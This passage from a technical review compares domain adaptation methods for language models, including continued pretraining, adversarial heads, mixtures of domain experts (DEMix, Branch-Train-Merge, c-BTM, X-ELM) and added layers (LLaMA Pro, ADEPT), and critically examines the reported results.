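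Continued pretraining has a practical advantage over an adversarial head, because a developer can measure its masked-prediction loss on held-out book reviews without any labels. That loss is an imperfect guide, since Gururangan and colleagues lowered it on reviews but saw only small gains on the tasks. An adversarial head has no comparable measure, because a high domain loss does not prove that the features are invariant.

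### Counting results across studies

Reviews can show whether a finding holds beyond a few datasets, but the studies they cover were narrow. Ramponi and Plank found in 2020 that adversarial training was the most widely used neural method for unsupervised domain adaptation in natural language processing. They also found that researchers focused too much on sentiment analysis and did too little to test each method across tasks or compare it with others. Neural methods based on pivots, which are features common to both domains, had been tested only on sentiment analysis. Ramponi and Plank did not describe how they searched for studies, so their table shows what researchers had tried but can't be used to count successes.

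Naik, Lehman and Rosé (2022), in *Adapting to the Long Tail*, selected papers more systematically. They were interested in text that standard benchmarks neglect, such as clinical notes and online conversations. They began with 25,141 abstracts from nine leading language-processing venues, up to December 2020. Of these, 382 mentioned "domain adaptation" or "transfer learning", and 266 remained after they removed papers on unsuitable topics such as machine translation. The final sample of 100 included every paper with at least 100 citations, plus a random selection of the others that had been cited at least once.

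For text classification, Naik and colleagues counted how often each type of method beat every alternative in every setting tested. Their "loss augmentation" category includes multi-task learning and regularisation as well as adversarial heads. "Feature augmentation" covers methods that align the domains through shared features.

| Type of method | Studies | Used as a baseline | Best in every setting | Mixed results |
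|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature augmentation | 25 | 12 | 6 | 7 |
| Loss augmentation | 21 | 8 | 11 | 2 |
| Pretraining | 13 | 4 | 8 | 1 |

Excluding studies that used a method only as a baseline, pretraining succeeded in 8 of 9 studies and loss augmentation in 11 of 13. These success rates are too close to rank the two, and the categories are too broad to assess continued pretraining or adversarial heads separately.

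The counts probably also overstate the success of both methods. Researchers usually publish a new method when it beats their baselines, and Naik and colleagues note that papers reporting harmful transfer are rare. Excluding cases where a method served as a baseline removes many of its losses to newer ones. If every baseline use counted as a failure, the success rates would fall to 62% for pretraining and 52% for loss augmentation. Leaving out uncited papers may add to the bias if disappointing results attract fewer citations. Most of the studies also had labels from the target domain, which the shop does not.

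### From news to clinical notes

Naik and colleagues then ran their own comparison without labels from the target domain. They trained BERT on labelled news articles and tested how well it found named entities or events in clinical notes. They compared an adversarial head, DAPT on unlabelled clinical text, self-training (a form of pseudo-labelling), and reweighting, which gives more weight to news text that resembles clinical text. All scores are F1. "Typed" means the model also had to name the kind of entity.

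| Task and test set | No adaptation | Adversarial head | DAPT | Self-training | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities, i2b2 2006 | 20.1 | 18.3 | 20.7 | 22.6 | 20.2 |
| Entities, i2b2 2010 | 15.7 | 21.7 | 19.1 | 8.3 | 17.9 |
| Entities, i2b2 2014 | 25.7 | 28.0 | 27.3 | 31.5 | 24.4 |
| Typed entities, i2b2 2006 | 13.3 | 16.0 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 14.2 |
| Typed entities, i2b2 2014 | 25.9 | 24.2 | 19.4 | 27.7 | 23.6 |
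| Events, i2b2 2012 | 23.3 | 27.8 | 16.6 | 18.2 | 26.6 |
| Events, MTSamples | 63.0 | 70.3 | 61.2 | 55.1 | 63.1 |

This is the strongest result against the 2020 suggestion. The adversarial head beat DAPT on six of the seven tests, and DAPT was never the best method. Compared with no adaptation, the head scored 2.8 points higher on average and DAPT scored 1.7 points lower. The shift from news to clinical notes is large, which should have favored continued pretraining.

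Naik and colleagues suggest that forgetting may have hurt DAPT. This is plausible because a model trained without clinical labels depends on what it learned from news, and further training on clinical text alone may weaken that knowledge. Han and Eisenstein's masked training did help without target labels, but they had mixed modern text into their historical corpus.

The results warrant caution because the paper doesn't report how much scores vary between runs, and some of the seven tests reuse the same notes. Most of the entity scores are also very low, partly because the news data labels people, organisations and places, while i2b2 2010 labels medical problems, tests and treatments. The event results are easier to interpret. The head gained 4.5 and 7.3 points on these, mostly by finding more of the events. But Lin and colleagues had found no benefit from adversarial training on clinical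 negation, so results conflict even among clinical tasks.

### Newer benchmarks of text models

Recent benchmarks mostly measure how much accuracy models lose under a shift, or test other remedies. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tests two general models from the Qwen3 family on tasks unlike those used for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the 0.6-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 57.5% to 64.2%, but left the 4-billion-parameter model at about 80%. The larger model did better without adaptation than the smaller one did with it. The smaller model gained 11 points on financial tweets but less than 1 point on bank customers' questions.

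*Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports that detectors of machine-written text still lose accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks, even after training on labelled data from several others combined. Some detectors usually score machine-written texts higher than human ones, but at a usable cut-off they label most human writing from unseen domains as machine-written. Like other settings, the cut-off has to be chosen without labels from the target domain.

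The range of tasks also remains narrow. *CTTA-T* (2025), which adapts text models while they are in use, covers question answering, reading comprehension and sentiment analysis. It describes such a limited selection as normal for its field. Ramponi and Plank had called for benchmarks with a wider range of tasks five years earlier.

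## Experiments on language models built from domain experts

Wright and Augenstein tested classifiers that split into domain experts only when fine-tuning began. Other researchers build the split into the language model itself, so that each expert learns to predict tokens in one kind of text. They usually compare these models with a dense model trained with the same amount of compute, and they mostly measure perplexity rather than accuracy on a task. Perplexity is $e^{L}$, where *L* is the average next-token loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of 5%.

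### One expert per domain

Each layer of a transformer has attention heads and a feedforward network, which processes each word's representation separately. In *DEMIX Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) replaced every feedforward network with eight parallel copies, one for each domain in their training corpus, and shared the attention weights across all domains. The domains were news sentences, longer news articles, computer science papers, medical papers, US court opinions, web pages, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews.

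During training, a document's source determines which expert processes it. A court opinion passes through the legal expert in every layer and updates only that expert and the shared weights. Each word therefore takes about as much computation as in a dense model, although the largest DEMix model has 7 billion parameters in total and the dense model has 1.3 billion. The study labels models by parameters per GPU, which is the size of the dense model that takes the same computation to train.

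Many other mixture-of-experts models learn which expert to send each token to. In the conference version of the paper, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2022) report that learned routing did worse than routing by source at a similar compute budget, especially on domains missing from the training corpus.

### The domain posterior

New text may come without a source label, or may fit several domains. DEMix then treats the domain *D* as unknown and estimates it from the text so far, $x_{<t}$, using Bayes' rule:

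$$p(D=j\mid x_{<t})=\frac{p(x_{<t}\mid D=j)\,p(D=j)}{\sum_k p(x_{<t}\mid D=k)\,p(D=k)}$$

The likelihood $p(x_{<t}\mid D=j)$ is the probability that expert *j* assigned to the text so far, and $p(D=j)$ is the prior probability of domain *j*. Together they determine the domain posterior, which provides the weights for combining the experts' predictions of the next word.

Suppose there are only two experts, medical and news, and the text so far is "The patient was given". The medical expert assigns this text a probability of 0.0008, and the news expert assigns it 0.0002. The medical expert gives "antibiotics" a 10% chance of being the next word, and the news expert gives it 1%. The table shows the combined prediction under two priors.

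| Prior: medical, news | Prior × likelihood: medical | Prior × likelihood: news | Posterior for medical | Probability of "antibiotics" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 80% | 8.2% |
| 10%, 90% | 0.00008 | 0.00018 | 31% | 3.8% |

The prior matters most when there is little text. If the medical expert gives each word a probability 10% higher than the news expert does, its likelihood after 100 words is nearly 14,000 times as high, so either prior leads to almost the same answer.

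Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues tried three priors: a uniform prior, a running average of the posteriors on earlier passages, and a cached prior computed from about 100,000 tokens of held-out text from the test domain. The next table gives average perplexity on the eight training domains and on eight unseen ones, which included tweets, legal contracts, computer code and Yelp reviews.

| Model | Training domains, 125M | Training domains, 1.3B | Unseen domains, 125M | Unseen domains, 1.3B |
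|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, equal text from each domain | 19.9 | 13.6 | 25.3 | 17.1 |
| The same, with a token naming the domain | 19.2 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 18.0 |
| DEMix, one expert | 18.4 | 13.8 | 28.8 | 21.1 |
| DEMix, plain average | | | 27.2 | 20.1 |
| DEMix, posterior with uniform prior | | | 24.5 | 18.7 |
| DEMix, posterior with cached prior | 17.8 | 13.4 | 21.4 | 17.0 |

On unseen domains, the posterior weights did much better than a plain average. Wright and Augenstein had mostly found no benefit from weighting experts unequally, but their experts were very similar. Experts on court opinions and Reddit comments make very different predictions, so the weights matter more. This fits the prediction that unequal weights help when some sources are clearly closer to the target than others. It probably also helps that Bayes' rule gives the weights without training an extra network.

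### A gain that shrinks with size

On the training domains, DEMix lowered perplexity relative to a balanced dense model from 19.9 to 17.8 at 125 million parameters per GPU, but only from 13.6 to 13.4 at 1.3 billion. The corresponding reduction in loss shrank from 0.11 to about 0.015. At the larger size, a dense model given a token naming the domain also reached 13.4, so on known domains the token worked as well as separate feedforward weights for each domain. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the 0.2 difference between DEMix and the balanced dense model may be chance.

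Results varied by domain. Compared with a dense model trained on the corpus in its natural proportions, the largest DEMix model lowered perplexity from 14.0 to 12.5 on product reviews and from 13.5 to 12.1 on computer science papers. It raised perplexity from 13.8 to 14.3 on web pages and from 12.5 to 13.1 on news articles. Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues suggest that broad domains such as web pages overlap with the others and benefit from shared weights. Part of the gain on reviews may come from training on more reviews, which made up only 3% of the original corpus.

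### A new expert or continued pretraining

DEMix can also adapt to a domain that was missing from its training corpus. The method computes the domain posterior on a sample of the new text, copies the most probable expert in every layer, and trains only the copy. It started from the medical expert for papers about COVID-19 and from the web expert for old books from Project Gutenberg.

Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues compared this with DAPT on the dense model, which updates every weight. They trained with each method for up to an hour on eight GPUs per new domain. The table shows the change in perplexity, with negative figures indicating improvement. The DEMix columns are for one model with all eight new experts added, and the dense columns are averages over eight separately adapted models.

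| Parameters per GPU | Dense DAPT: new domains | Dense DAPT: original domains | DEMix: new domains | DEMix: original domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | −55% | +70% | −25% | −1% |
| 350M | −47% | +21% | −23% | −1% |
| 760M | −38% | +17% | −22% | −1% |
| 1.3B | −44% | +21% | −26% | 0% |

On average, continued pretraining of the dense model (dense DAPT) improved performance on new domains more than adding an expert to DEMix did, but it caused substantial forgetting. Part of the difference in improvement reflects the dense model's worse starting point, since mixing the original experts had already helped DEMix on unseen text. The new expert beat dense DAPT on COVID-19 papers and language-processing papers, which closely resemble existing domains, and came close to it on Gutenberg books.

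DEMix avoids forgetting because the original experts and the shared weights stay frozen. The dense model, however, trained only on new text during adaptation. Mixing in some of the original text would probably have reduced its forgetting, as it did in the experiments on continued pretraining, but the study did not test this.

In the smallest model, removing a domain's expert raised perplexity on that domain from 18.2 to 28.5 on average, close to the 30.6 of a model never trained on the domain. Most of what the model learned about a domain therefore seems to be in that domain's expert, though the shared weights may retain some of it.

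### Branch-Train-Merge

Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, made each expert a complete language model. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train one ordinary model, called the seed, on a varied corpus.
2. Copy the seed once for each domain.
3. Train each copy only on text from its own domain, with no communication between copies.
4. Combine the experts, either by weighting their predictions with the domain posterior (ensembling) or by averaging their weights into one model.

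The experiments used the same 16 domains as the DEMix study, and the main ones used half of the training steps to train the seed model. The table shows average perplexity over all 16 domains, with the total number of parameters in brackets.

| Size of each expert | Dense | DEMix | Branch-Train-Merge ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 22.5 (125M) | 20.8 (512M) | 19.8 (1B) |
| 350M | 18.5 (350M) | 17.5 (1.8B) | 16.7 (2.8B) |
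| 750M | 17.0 (750M) | 15.6 (3.8B) | 15.0 (6B) |
| 1.3B | 16.3 (1.3B) | 15.6 (7B) | 14.6 (10.4B) |

The ensemble's perplexity was 10% to 12% lower than the dense model's at every size, so its advantage did not shrink with scale in this range. Across eight repeated runs at the smallest size, the standard deviation was 0.14 for the dense model, 0.05 for the ensemble and 0.63 for DEMix. The gap between the ensemble and the dense model is therefore much too large to be due to chance, but small differences between single runs of DEMix are less reliable.

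Separate training also has practical advantages. At the largest size, the branches completed 33% more updates per second than the dense model because their GPUs did not have to exchange results across domains. The owners of private datasets could also train experts without sharing their text. *FlexOlmo* (2025) is designed for this case. Its experts train independently on closed datasets and then join a shared model, and users can leave out any expert whose data they are not permitted to use.

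### Specialisation or extra parameters

These comparisons match training compute but not the number of parameters. The largest ensemble has eight times as many as the dense model, so the extra parameters might explain the results. Wright and Augenstein's experiment had the same problem. Li, Gururangan and colleagues added a control for this by pooling the text, splitting it at random into eight parts, and training a branch on each. At the largest size, this control has the same training compute and the same 10.4 billion parameters as the domain experts. They also trained domain experts from random weights instead of a seed model.

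| Model at the largest size | Training domains | Unseen domains | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 14.2 | 18.4 | 16.3 |
| Eight branches, random split | 17.4 | 20.4 | 18.9 |
| Eight domain experts, no seed | 13.3 | 17.8 | 15.6 |
| Eight domain experts from a seed | 13.0 | 16.3 | 14.6 |

The random-split ensemble did worse than the single dense model, so extra parameters and averaging do not explain the gain. Splitting the training budget eight ways hurts each branch, because it sees much less text than the dense model. Specialisation apparently makes up for this, while random splits leave eight undertrained models that make similar mistakes.

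The control may exaggerate the penalty for random splits. The dense baseline trained on equal amounts of text from each domain, whereas pooling the domains for the random splits may have restored their original proportions, in which Reddit comments are the largest share. But a dense model trained without balancing averaged about 17.3, still much better than the random-split ensemble.

Weight averaging produces a single model no larger than the dense one, so the two can be compared at equal inference size. The average is $\theta=\sum_j w_j\theta_j$, where $\theta_j$ are the weights of expert *j* and $w_j$ is its share. The next table covers only the training domains.

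| Way of using the experts | 125M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model, for comparison | 19.9 | 14.2 |
| Average of weights, equal shares | 47.4 | 18.0 |
| Single most probable expert | 18.0 | 13.8 |
| Average of weights, shares from the domain posterior | 18.0 | 13.4 |
| Ensemble of predictions | 17.2 | 13.0 |

The averaged model beat the dense model when its shares came from the posterior, and it needed no extra computation per word. But each target domain needs a different average, so a user still has to store all eight experts. Equal shares did badly, and averaging experts without a common seed gave perplexities in the thousands.

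Later studies also found weight averaging fragile. In *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026), experts trained on one domain fell below their base model on others, and no average of two experts matched each expert on its own domain. Averages worked better when each branch had trained on a mixture of domains. Training on mixtures gives up some of the isolation that Branch-Train-Merge relies on, but it keeps the branches similar enough to combine.

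### Each branch is continued pretraining

Branch-Train-Merge applies DAPT eight times to the same seed model, training each branch on its own domain. It then changes the architecture by keeping all eight resulting models and combining them. The method therefore uses both strategies that Wright and Augenstein contrasted.

Suppose the dense model trains on 800 units of text, 100 from each of eight domains. If the seed model uses half of this budget, it sees 50 units from each domain, and each branch then sees 50 more from its own. The finished expert has seen 100 units from its own domain, just like the dense model, but only 350 from the other domains instead of 700. Yet the most probable expert reached a perplexity of 13.8 on the training domains, against 14.2 for the dense model. Concentrating on one domain at the end of training evidently more than made up for seeing less text from the others.

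The ensemble lowered perplexity on these domains by 1.2 points at the largest size. Choosing one continued-pretraining run for each domain accounts for 0.4 of this, and combining the runs accounts for the other 0.8. At the smallest size, choosing one run accounts for 1.9 of the 2.7 points. These shares are rough because they come from average perplexities and mostly single runs, but both parts of the method seem to help.

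The seed's training data also affected the results. With the smallest models, average perplexity was 20.0 with a seed trained on all eight domains, 20.5 with one trained on Wikipedia, and 22.0 with one trained only on JavaScript code, compared with 22.7 for the dense model. The Wikipedia version is very close to ordinary DAPT, since general pretraining is followed by training on a single domain. Results were similar when the seed received anywhere from 20% to 80% of the budget, though a larger share favoured unseen domains over the training domains.

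Li, Gururangan and colleagues then extended the method to 64 domains, adding experts in batches and starting each new expert from a weighted average of existing ones. The 64 experts, with 350 million parameters each, took 2,565 GPU hours to reach about the same perplexity as a 1.3-billion-parameter dense model that took 6,144. The 64 domains included separate ones for book reviews and film reviews. For reviews from IMDB, which had no expert of its own, the posterior put 66% of the weight on film and television reviews and 11% on book reviews. Using only the eight most probable experts gave almost the same perplexity as using all 64.

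### Domains found by clustering

Large web collections often lack useful records of where each text came from. *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* (Gururangan, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore groups documents automatically by their vocabulary and trains one expert on each group. The method, called c-BTM (Cluster-Branch-Train-Merge), makes the groups equal in size because otherwise some experts would have too little text.

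The weights come from distances rather than Bayes' rule, so the method does not have to run every expert to find the relevant ones. If the text so far lies at distance $d_j$ from the centre of group *j*, expert *j* gets a weight proportional to

$$e^{-d_j^2/T}$$

where a low value of *T* concentrates the weight on the nearest groups. They mostly used *T* = 0.1. With two groups at squared distances of 0.5 and 0.7, the nearer expert gets 88% of the weight.

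All experts started from OPT, a public language model from Meta, and trained on either web pages or scientific papers. The baseline was a single copy of OPT trained on the same text, which is ordinary continued pretraining. This comparison is more direct than the one in Branch-Train-Merge because the experts and the baseline started from the same pretrained model and had the same budget for further training.

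Using more than one group gave lower perplexity than using a single group at every budget tested. The best number of groups rose with the amount of text, up to 16 groups at 168 billion tokens. With too many groups, each expert had too little text to learn from. The gains were smaller when the experts had 6.7 billion parameters instead of 1.3 billion, possibly because the larger OPT model had already received much more pretraining computation.

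Using only the nearest expert still gave lower perplexity than the dense model with the same computation per word. With four of 16 experts active, c-BTM matched the perplexity of a 6.7-billion-parameter dense model using 29% of the training computation. Random groups again did worse than the dense model, this time on a corpus without source labels, and the gap grew with the number of groups. On a corpus with source labels, automatic grouping worked slightly better than grouping by label.

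### Languages instead of domains

*Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (Blevins, Limisiewicz and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to languages, which share the limited capacity of a single multilingual model. X-ELM, the paper's method, starts from XGLM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters. It trains eight experts, each on two languages paired by similarity in grammar and other linguistic features. The baseline is again continued pretraining of one model on all 16 languages.

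| Further training | XGLM | Dense continued pretraining | Eight experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 billion tokens | 14.74 | 12.97 | 12.19 |
| 21 billion tokens | 14.74 | 12.68 | 11.77 |

The experts, used one at a time, beat the dense model on all 16 languages at both training budgets. The paper reports an average gain of 1.20 points over dense training, but that figure compares experts trained on 21 billion tokens with a dense model trained on 10.5 billion. At equal budgets the gain is 0.78 or 0.91 points, depending on the budget. Training one expert per language gave worse results than training one per pair of languages, except for Swahili. Narrower specialisation therefore isn't always better, even when the boundaries between domains are clear.

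X-ELM also adapts to new languages. For example, Blevins and colleagues started an Azerbaijani expert from the one that covered Turkish and trained it on both languages. Perplexity on Azerbaijani reached 32.7, against 65.7 when they continued training the dense model on all the new languages and their relatives together. The experts' advantage was similar on Hebrew (26.2 against 53.1) but small on Polish and Swedish. The dense model got worse by an average of 1.9 points on the languages left out of this phase, while the existing experts did not change.

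### Perplexity and task performance

The DEMix and Branch-Train-Merge papers measure only perplexity. Perplexity averages over every token, but a task such as sentiment classification depends on a few of them. A model can lower its perplexity on reviews by learning product names and stock phrases without getting better at telling praise from complaint.

Gururangan, Li and colleagues tested c-BTM on six classification tasks covering topics, sentiment and hate speech. They gave the models eight labelled examples in the input and did no fine-tuning.

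| Model | Parameters used per word | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, no further training | 1.3B | 65.3 |
| Dense continued pretraining | 1.3B | 66.2 |
| 16 experts, one active | 1.3B | 65.4 |
| 16 experts, four active | 5.2B | 68.8 |
| 16 experts, all active | 20.8B | 69.9 |
| Dense continued pretraining, larger OPT | 6.7B | 69.0 |

With one active expert, c-BTM had beaten the dense model on perplexity, but it was slightly less accurate on these tasks. The paper describes a single expert as usually better than the dense model here, but in its own table the expert is behind on four of the six tasks. Accuracy rose when more experts were active, which also takes more computation per word. Training the experts still seems efficient, since the 6.7-billion-parameter model took at least 3.5 times as much computation. The results don't show an advantage for c-BTM when computation per word is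 equal.

The best expert for a task may also not be the one trained on the most similar text. Gururangan, Li and colleagues got higher accuracy when they chose experts by their performance on the labelled examples instead of by similarity. A shop with a few labelled book reviews could do the same, but one with only unlabelled reviews would have to rely on similarity.

The gap between perplexity and task performance is clearer in the multilingual study. Continued pretraining lowered the dense model's perplexity on all 16 languages. But when Blevins and colleagues tested it without worked examples, it scored slightly below the original XGLM on all three tasks: language inference, choosing a story's ending, and recognising paraphrases. The experts trained on language pairs had the best perplexity. They scored 0.1 points below the dense model on language inference, 1.7 points above it on story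 endings, and 1.4 points above it on paraphrases. On paraphrases, every model was within about 2 points of guessing. With 1,000 test examples per language, the standard error was about 1.6 points per language before averaging, so these differences are weak evidence either way.

None of these experiments fine-tunes a model on labels from one domain and tests it on another, which is the shop's problem.

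More recent work tests separately trained experts on a wider range of tasks. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) trained experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety from a 7-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions, then combined them with a small learned router. The combined model averaged 49.1 across seven benchmark categories, compared with 45.3 for a dense model trained on the new material in sequence. However, the mathematics and code experts were first trained on large domain corpora and the dense model was not, so the comparison can't separate the effect of using separate experts from that of continued pretraining.

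A dense model whose training did include the phase, retrained from an earlier checkpoint on all the domains together, scored 50.5 with far fewer parameters. Its advantage came mainly from code, where it scored 59.6 against the experts' 49.9. Updating the experts takes less compute, because changing one domain requires retraining only that expert and the router. However, they lost some of the original model's chat ability, scoring 38.7 on chat benchmarks against its 48.9, almost the same drop as in the dense model trained in sequence.

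## Experiments that add layers or experts during continued pretraining

Many developers now want a finished large model to learn a domain without losing its other abilities. One option is to add layers or experts and train them on the domain's text. Like Branch-Train-Merge, this combines continued pretraining with a change of architecture. The natural baseline is the original model trained on the same text with all its weights free to change. Models with added parameters usually beat that baseline, but they also need more compute to run, and some of the baselines were probably weak.

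### New layers between frozen ones

In *LLaMA Pro*, Wu, Gan and colleagues (2024) copied some of a model's layers, inserted the copies between the originals, and trained only the copies. A transformer layer computes *x* + *f*(*x*), where *x* is its input. If a copy's output matrices start at zero, *f*(*x*) is zero and the copy passes *x* along unchanged, so the enlarged model starts out making the same predictions as the original.

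"LLaMA Pro: Progressive LLaMA with Block Expansion" describes enlarging LLaMA2-7B from 32 layers to 40 and training the new layers on 80 billion tokens of code and mathematics. The model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, rose from 13.1% to 28.7%, while its average on five general tests hardly changed (58.3 before, 58.6 after). Meta's CodeLLaMA-7B, made by continuing to train the same base model on code without adding layers, scored 33.5% on HumanEval but only 46.7 on the general tests. However, CodeLLaMA was trained on 500 billion tokens, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of adding layers.

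A smaller experiment on legal text gives a fairer comparison because every method used the same corpus. The experiment measures how well the model recognises unfair clauses in online terms of service.

| Method | General tests | Unfair clauses |
|---|---|---|
| All weights updated | 55.0 | 70.6 |
| Low-rank adapter | 58.2 | 65.3 |
| One extra expert in every layer | 56.6 | 67.3 |
| 4 new layers | 55.9 | 71.3 |
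| 8 new layers | 56.7 | 75.1 |
| 16 new layers | 56.4 | 75.2 |
| 8 new layers, all at the top | 56.2 | 61.0 |

The model with eight interleaved layers scored 4.5 points higher than the fully updated model on the legal test and 1.7 points higher on the general ones. But freezing the original weights did not prevent forgetting. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, the original model scored 46.9, the model with eight new layers 41.7, and the fully updated model 41.1. Every text has to pass through the new layers, which were trained only on legal documents.

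The baseline may also have had an unsuitable learning rate. Wu and colleagues list a single peak rate for the legal experiments, and a rate that suits layers starting from zero could be too high for weights that are already well trained. When they later enlarged Mistral-7B, they cut the rate to a tenth. They also used these same test scores to choose how many layers to add. They chose eight, but with four the lead on the legal test was only 0.7 points.

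The low-rank adapter (LoRA) led to the least forgetting but scored lower on the legal test than full updating. It freezes each weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices, which limits how far the layer can change. *CP-MoE* (Liu, Nguyen and Salim, 2026) routes inputs among several such adapters, but it studies sequences of labelled tasks rather than continued pretraining.

### ADEPT: choosing where to add layers and how fast to train them

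LLaMA Pro spaces its new layers evenly. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *ADEPT*, argue that they should go where the model's general abilities depend least on the existing layers. To find these places, ADEPT skips one layer at a time and measures how much the loss rises on 580 general-knowledge questions in English and Chinese:

$$I_l = L_{\text{without layer } l} - L$$

ADEPT scores each layer by how much the loss rises when that layer is removed. If the loss is 1.00 with every layer in place, 1.40 without layer 3 and 1.02 without layer 25, the scores are 0.40 and 0.02, so layer 25 is the better one to duplicate. ADEPT copies the lowest-scoring layers, usually four of them, sets the copies' output matrices to zero as LLaMA Pro does, and freezes the originals. In a Qwen3 model with 28 layers, numbered from 0, it copied layers 22, 23, 25 and 27.

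The second part of the method sets learning rates inside the new layers. ADEPT divides each layer into units, such as one projection matrix of the attention heads, and gives unit *U* an importance score and a learning rate:

$$I_U = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{j\in U}\theta_j\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j},\qquad \eta_U = 2(1-I_U)\,\eta$$

Here $\theta_j$ are the unit's weights and $\eta$ is the base rate. The score estimates how much the loss depends on the unit. A unit with a score of 0.9 trains at 0.2 times the base rate, and one with a score of 0.1 trains at 1.8 times the base rate. ADEPT recalculates the scores every 500 steps.

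As written, this rule gives every unit the same score when training starts. The output matrices are zero, so their scores are zero, and they also block the gradient to every other weight in the new layer. Every unit therefore starts at twice the base rate, and the scores can differ only after training has changed the layer's weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models on about 15 billion tokens of mathematical text and 16 billion of medical text, with three passes over each. The table gives average scores on three tests for each domain and on two general exams, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, CMMLU.

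| Model and training text | Domain: original | Domain: all weights updated | Domain: ADEPT | General: original | General: all weights updated | General: ADEPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 63.4 | 60.9 | 68.5 | 64.7 | 61.5 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 71.2 | 68.0 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 71.7 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 73.8 | 76.0 | 79.2 | 79.5 | 76.7 | 79.5 |
| Llama3-8B, mathematics | 58.3 | 62.4 | 63.7 | 58.1 | 53.9 | 58.6 |
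| Qwen3-1.7B, medicine | 60.4 | 59.6 | 62.7 | 64.7 | 61.1 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, medicine | 74.7 | 73.7 | 76.3 | 75.6 | 71.1 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, medicine | 78.1 | 80.1 | 81.6 | 79.5 | 76.4 | 79.4 |
| Llama3-8B, medicine | 46.9 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 58.1 | 55.3 | 58.5 |

The ADEPT paper reports gains over updating all parameters of up to 5.58% on the target domain and 5.76% on general tests. Neither figure matches the simple averages of its main results, which put ADEPT ahead by 0.8 to 7.6 points on the domain tests and 2.8 to 4.7 points on the general tests.

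The evidence that ADEPT reduces forgetting is more consistent than the evidence that it improves domain learning. ADEPT stayed within 0.1 points of the original model's general score or exceeded it in all eight cases, while full updating always lowered it. The domain gains are harder to interpret because full updating was a weak baseline. It made the two smaller Qwen models worse in both domains, even though the mathematics training used 15 billion tokens. Two of the three tests used for mathematics also consist of school science questions, so part of ADEPT's lead on them may come from retained general knowledge. Llama3-8B had the most room to improve in medicine, where both methods gained about 16 points and finished within a point of each other.

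Adding general text to the training mixture is a simpler way to reduce forgetting. When Zhang and colleagues made it about 11% of the mixture and updated every weight, general scores were on average 1.2 points higher than with domain text alone, about a third of ADEPT's improvement. Chen and colleagues judge in their survey that replaying old data remains competitive at the scale of pretraining, while added modules suit fine-tuning better. ADEPT's results suggest otherwise, but Zhang and colleagues tested only one, fairly small, share of general text.

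### Added capacity or selective updating

ADEPT adds new layers and trains them in a different way, so its lead could come from either change. Zhang and colleagues repeated the medical training with each part removed in turn. The table shows the average score on two Chinese medical exams.

| Version | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| ADEPT | 68.7 | 64.4 |
| No new layers, unit learning rates on selected original layers | 59.6 | 56.8 |
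| New layers, one learning rate | 65.3 | 54.0 |
| Evenly spaced new layers, one learning rate | 65.0 | 50.5 |
| No new layers, all weights updated | 65.1 | 64.1 |

For Qwen, removing the new layers appears to hurt performance the most. But all five of the paper's scores for the version without them, on general and medical tests, are identical to those it reports elsewhere for a low-rank adapter. One of the two rows is probably a copying error, so this result is weak evidence that added capacity helps.

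For Llama, removing the per-unit learning rates lowered performance more (10.4 points) than removing the new layers did (7.6 points). New layers trained at one ordinary rate did no better than full updating on Qwen and about 10 points worse on Llama. Much of ADEPT's domain gain therefore seems to depend on how it trains the layers. Since its rule starts every unit at twice the base rate, some of that benefit may come from training the new layers faster. The study does not include a run with a higher uniform rate, which would have tested this.

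A test that varied the number of new layers gives better evidence that added capacity helps. Llama3-8B averaged 50.1 on three medical tests with one new layer, 59.5 with four, 63.3 with eight and 66.0 with sixteen, and its general scores barely changed. Sixteen new layers beat full updating by 3.5 points but made the model 50% deeper. The Qwen models started with more knowledge of Chinese medicine and generally did best with four new layers, so extra layers seem to help most when the model has a lot to learn.

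The position of the added layers matters too, though how it is chosen may matter less. On Qwen3-1.7B, the layers selected by ADEPT gave an average medical score of 62.7, compared with 62.0 for layers spaced evenly through the upper part of the network and 61.0 for layers spaced evenly through the whole network. Using two other importance measures led to almost the same layers as ADEPT but scores of 61.2 and 61.4, so differences of about a point may not mean much. The study does not report how much scores varied between runs.

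Placing new layers late in the network also makes training faster, because the gradient calculation can stop at the lowest new layer. Training on medical text took ADEPT 43% to 51% of the time full updating took, compared with 62% to 75% for LLaMA Pro. The low-rank adapter took slightly longer than full updating.

ADEPT chooses its layers using practice questions from the same two exams that measure general ability. When Zhang and colleagues replaced these questions with ordinary educational web pages, general scores stayed about the same, but the medical average for Qwen3-8B fell from 81.6 to 79.6, just below the 80.1 achieved by full updating. So the domain gain is more sensitive to the method's details than the reduction in forgetting is.

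### Joining separately trained experts with a router

To combine two domains in one model, Zhang and colleagues averaged new layers trained on mathematics with new layers trained on medicine. In Qwen3-1.7B, the averaged layers kept about a quarter of the gain on school mathematics problems and less than a tenth of the gain on medicine.

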